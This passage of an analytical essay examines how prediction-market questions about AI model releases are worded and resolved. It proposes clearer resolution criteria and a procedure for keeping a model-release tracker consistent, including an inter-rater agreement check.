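Some problems come from careless copying. Solflare's *When will Anthropic release Mythos?*, a page where a crypto wallet offers Kalshi's contracts, names OpenAI as the source that verifies Anthropic's release. The page also bars the source's employees from trading. Read literally, that ban covers OpenAI's staff instead of Anthropic's, although a separate ban on insider trading should still cover Anthropic's. ClearMarket's *Will Anthropic release Mythos by 2025?* (2026) also links to OpenAI in its record, finds no committed source in the rules and grades their clarity C. Its title gives the wrong year, since the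 contracts run to 2027.

Polymarket's text has errors too. In August 2026, the general description of Orrery's *GPT-6 released by…?* still gave a deadline of 31 December 2025, although the contracts listed below it had deadlines up to the end of 2026. A trader could work out the real deadline from each contract's title, but a program that read only the description would have treated the question as finished.

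Polymarket handled Fable 5's suspension on 12 June by opening new questions, which is better than changing old ones. One was whether Anthropic would restore Fable 5 to American customers by 26 June. The definition in Struct (2026) also covers Claude Mythos 5, which the US government approved for return to some American organisations on the day of the deadline. Under that definition alone, the question could have resolved Yes while the public still had no access to Fable 5.

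Another question, copied by Struct (2026), was about whether Mythos 5 would return to at least one American partner by 22 June. Its background paragraph gives April as the month Anthropic released Mythos 5 to partners, but the model released that month was Mythos Preview. This mistake probably wouldn't affect the answer, but anyone who used the paragraph to fill in a tracker would get the release date wrong by two months.

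### How much a name was worth

In early September, Kalshi had separate questions on whether OpenAI would release Astra and whether it would release "a model called GPT-6 or greater", so traders could separate the date of OpenAI's next model from its name. On 2 September, the day before the launch, Astra traded at about 98.5% and GPT-6 at about 88% for a release before 1 October (Hari, 2026, *GPT-6 Release Date Odds*).

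Any release that satisfied the GPT-6 question would almost certainly satisfy the Astra question too. Dividing the prices therefore gives the implied chance that Astra would have the GPT-6 name if OpenAI released it in time:

0.88 ÷ 0.985 ≈ 89%

This figure was less stable than it looks. The GPT-6 contract had traded as low as 17 cents that morning before rising above 80 around lunchtime, although OpenAI published nothing that day. Hari also gave six AI models the rules and the public record without the prices. Their median estimate that the name would be GPT-6 was 39%, mainly because OpenAI had always called the model Astra and had recently preferred point releases. OpenAI then named it GPT-6 Astra. The traders were closer, but one outcome isn't enough to tell which method is more reliable.

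Polymarket's GPT-6 rules were looser than Kalshi's because they also accepted a recognised successor to GPT-5 under another name. If traders had given that clause much weight, Polymarket's price should have been higher than Kalshi's. But Polymarket's price for a release by 15 September was 87.5%, inside Kalshi's range of 84% to 89% for a release before 16 September, so traders apparently based their prices on the name and ignored the rest of the definition.

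The name "GPT-6 Astra" satisfied both pairs of questions. Polymarket's *OpenAI’s Astra released by…?* (2026) had listed it as a qualifying name a month earlier. The model met the access requirement a day later, on 4 September, when OpenAI opened it to its $100 plan. Kalshi counts access through an expensive subscription, so under its rules the contracts with later September and October deadlines should resolve Yes.

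Polymarket's contract for Astra by 3 September, which traded at 85.5% the day before, is harder to resolve. A strict reading gives No because the first customers had only private access, but someone who treats the announcement of a public rollout as the release could argue for Yes. According to Orrery, holders of a digital token called UMA decide the outcome on Polymarket when the source is ambiguous, while ClearMarket lists Kalshi's own staff as the arbiters there. In borderline cases, forecasters have to predict how the arbiter will rule as well as what the developer will do.

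Polymarket seems to have learned from these cases in its next question, *GPT Astra 6.1+ released by...?* (2026). The question opened on 4 September and requires a public OpenAI model with "Astra" in its name and a version number of 6.1 or higher. It excludes new modes and snapshots of GPT-6 Astra, and models from other lines such as Sol. OpenAI later cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, so a question about that model alone would depend on a release that may never happen. The words "or higher" kept Polymarket's question useful. GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, missed the October deadline but meets the terms of the December contract.

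### Letting a leaderboard decide

Some questions are resolved by a public ranking, which avoids arguments about capability. Polymarket's "best AI model" questions have used Chatbot Arena and broken ties by alphabetical order of company name, so Anthropic would win a tie with Google. This tie-break is unrelated to which model is better, but forecasters know it in advance.

A leaderboard rule needs more detail than the name of the website. Struct shows the rules for a question about the first Arena score of a Mythos model. They specify the coding leaderboard, the "Score" column and the style control setting. Style control adjusts ratings for features such as answer length and formatting, so changing the setting can change how models rank. The rules use the displayed score even if a more precise one exists elsewhere. If several qualifying models join the leaderboard on the same day, the highest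 score counts.

This makes the question easy to settle, but the answer depends on what Arena voters prefer. A developer can improve its position with a model tuned for conversation, as Meta did with Llama 4. The question is therefore better for forecasting the leaderboard than for forecasting general capability.

### Rewriting a vague question

Suppose the question "Will a new frontier model be released by March?" opens on 1 December 2026. "By March" could mean before 1 March or before 1 April, and the question doesn't define "frontier". The table uses release counts for the year to 3 September and assumes a constant release rate.

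| Meaning of "new frontier model" | Count in the year | Chance before 1 March 2027 | Chance before 1 April 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new GPT generation | 1 | 22% | 28% |
| An ECI record by at least 2 points | 5 | 71% | 81% |
| Any ECI record, counted by date | 8 | 86% | 93% |

The figures are rough, but two forecasters with the same view of AI progress could answer 22% and 93%, and both would be reasonable.

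Using the developer's own description doesn't solve the problem. Polymarket's *Will OpenAI release a new frontier model by...?* includes models that OpenAI describes as among its most capable. This rule is simple to check, but it lets OpenAI's marketing staff influence the answer.

A better version of the question would be: "Between 1 December 2026 and 28 February 2027, will any developer make generally available an AI model that scores at least 2 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index than every model generally available before it?" The resolution criteria need a clause for each point that could cause a dispute.

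| Part | Clause | A case it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Compare the model with every model generally available on an earlier date. Take all ECI scores from the data Epoch AI shows on 31 March 2027. | Claude Fable 5, whose record depended on the date of the scores |
| Unit | Count a model with its own version name. Ignore new modes, effort settings, dated checkpoints, and versions that differ only in name or safeguards. | GPT-6 Pro, which is another name for GPT-6 Astra |
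| Date | Use the first day of general availability, in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). | A launch on the evening of 28 February in California, which is already 1 March in UTC |
| Access | Any customer in at least one country can sign up and use the model, free or at a published price. Vetted access and unfilled waiting lists don't count. In a gradual rollout, use the day the first ordinary customers get access. | GPT-6 Astra, which gets 4 September and not 3 September |
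| Source | Use the developer's official pages for access and Epoch AI's published data for scores. | A leaked benchmark result, which doesn't count |
| Fallback | If Epoch AI has no score for a model by 31 March, use the current Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and require a higher score than every earlier generally available model. If neither has a score, the model doesn't count. | A model released too late in February for Epoch AI to score |
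| Withdrawal | A model still counts if its developer later withdraws it. Its return isn't a new release, and it remains in the comparison. | Fable 5, which Anthropic suspended in June |

The extra month before settlement matters because, if the release and the score were both due by 28 February, a model released in the last week could miss out only because nobody had tested it yet. Forecasters would then partly be predicting how quickly Epoch AI tests new models.

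The fallback can give a different result from the main rule because the two indices can disagree. GPT-6 Astra set a clear record on ECI but only tied on the other index, so it would have counted under the main rule and failed under the fallback. To avoid that risk, a question writer could extend the settlement date instead, though forecasters would wait longer for an answer.

The withdrawal clause depends on the purpose of the forecast. One day of public access is enough to show that a developer had built the model and was willing to sell it. For a forecast of economic effects, a question writer might require 30 consecutive days on the market. Fable 5 would then have qualified at the end of July rather than on 9 June.

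Comparing new models only with generally available ones is also a choice. If a restricted model scores 180 and the best public one scores 173, a new public model that scores 176 counts, because the question is about what customers can use. A forecast of the best AI anywhere should include restricted models in the comparison, and its access clause should accept limited previews.

Before publishing, the writer should apply the criteria to the previous year. On Epoch AI's September scores, with GPT-6 Astra's launch score added, this question would have had qualifying releases on five dates. The writer should then name the person or panel who will settle the question and state how they will handle unforeseen cases. A clarification should have a date and explain the existing criteria without changing them. If the criteria need to change, it is safest to leave the old question as it is and open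 a new one.

### Maintaining the list

A release tracker needs the same discipline, because forecasters will use it to calculate base rates and perhaps to settle questions. One or two people can follow the procedure below.

1. Write the inclusion rule before collecting any data. Someone who has already seen the list may, without meaning to, choose a rule that keeps the expected models. If the rule later produces an odd result, record it as an odd result before deciding whether to change anything.
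2. Record the evidence for each entry, with a saved copy of the source. Developers and exchanges change their pages, and the Mythos rules show how hard it is to reconstruct an earlier version afterwards.
3. Date every change to the rule, and write down the old wording, the new wording, the reason and the models affected. Log corrections separately. Fixing a wrong release date doesn't change the rule.
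4. Keep every published version of the list, so that a reader can repeat a forecast with the data its author had.
5. Have two people classify the same ten models without consulting each other, and rewrite the clauses on which they disagree. Repeat this after each change to the rule.
6. Publish every count and growth rate under at least two rules.

When a rule changes, the tracker should apply both versions to at least one full year. In an invented example, the old rule counts 10 models in 2025 and a stricter new rule counts 9 in 2026. Releases appear to have fallen, but applying the old rule to 2026 gives 12, an increase of a fifth.

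The ten-model test works best with difficult cases. A useful set from 2026 would be Claude Mythos Preview, Mythos 5.2, GPT-6.1 Astra, GPT-6 Cyber, GPT-5.6 Luna, Kimi K3, Gemini 4 Carbon and the August version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, plus GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5 as easier cases. Each person should record the release date and the unit along with the decision to include or exclude the model, because two people can agree that Carbon belongs on the list but give it release dates two weeks apart.

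Simple agreement can look better than it is, because two people who guess will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If each person includes five of the ten models and they agree on eight, observed agreement is 80%. Two people who each included half the models at random would agree 50% of the time. Kappa is then (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.6, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

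Ten models are too few to measure reliability precisely. Even if the models were chosen at random and two people agreed on all ten, the true disagreement rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. The exercise is mainly an easy way to find bad clauses. If both people hesitate over Mythos 5.2, the access rule needs more work even if kappa is high.

The two published rules should differ on a point that readers are likely to dispute. For a forecast of the next record, one rule could count every ECI record and the other only records that beat the previous one by at least 2 points, which gives forecasts of 86% and 71% for the three months in the example above. For a growth rate, the tracker could show one line that dates models by first outside use and another that dates them by general availability. If the rules differed only in a minor exclusion, they would nearly always agree, and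 the result would look more robust than it is.
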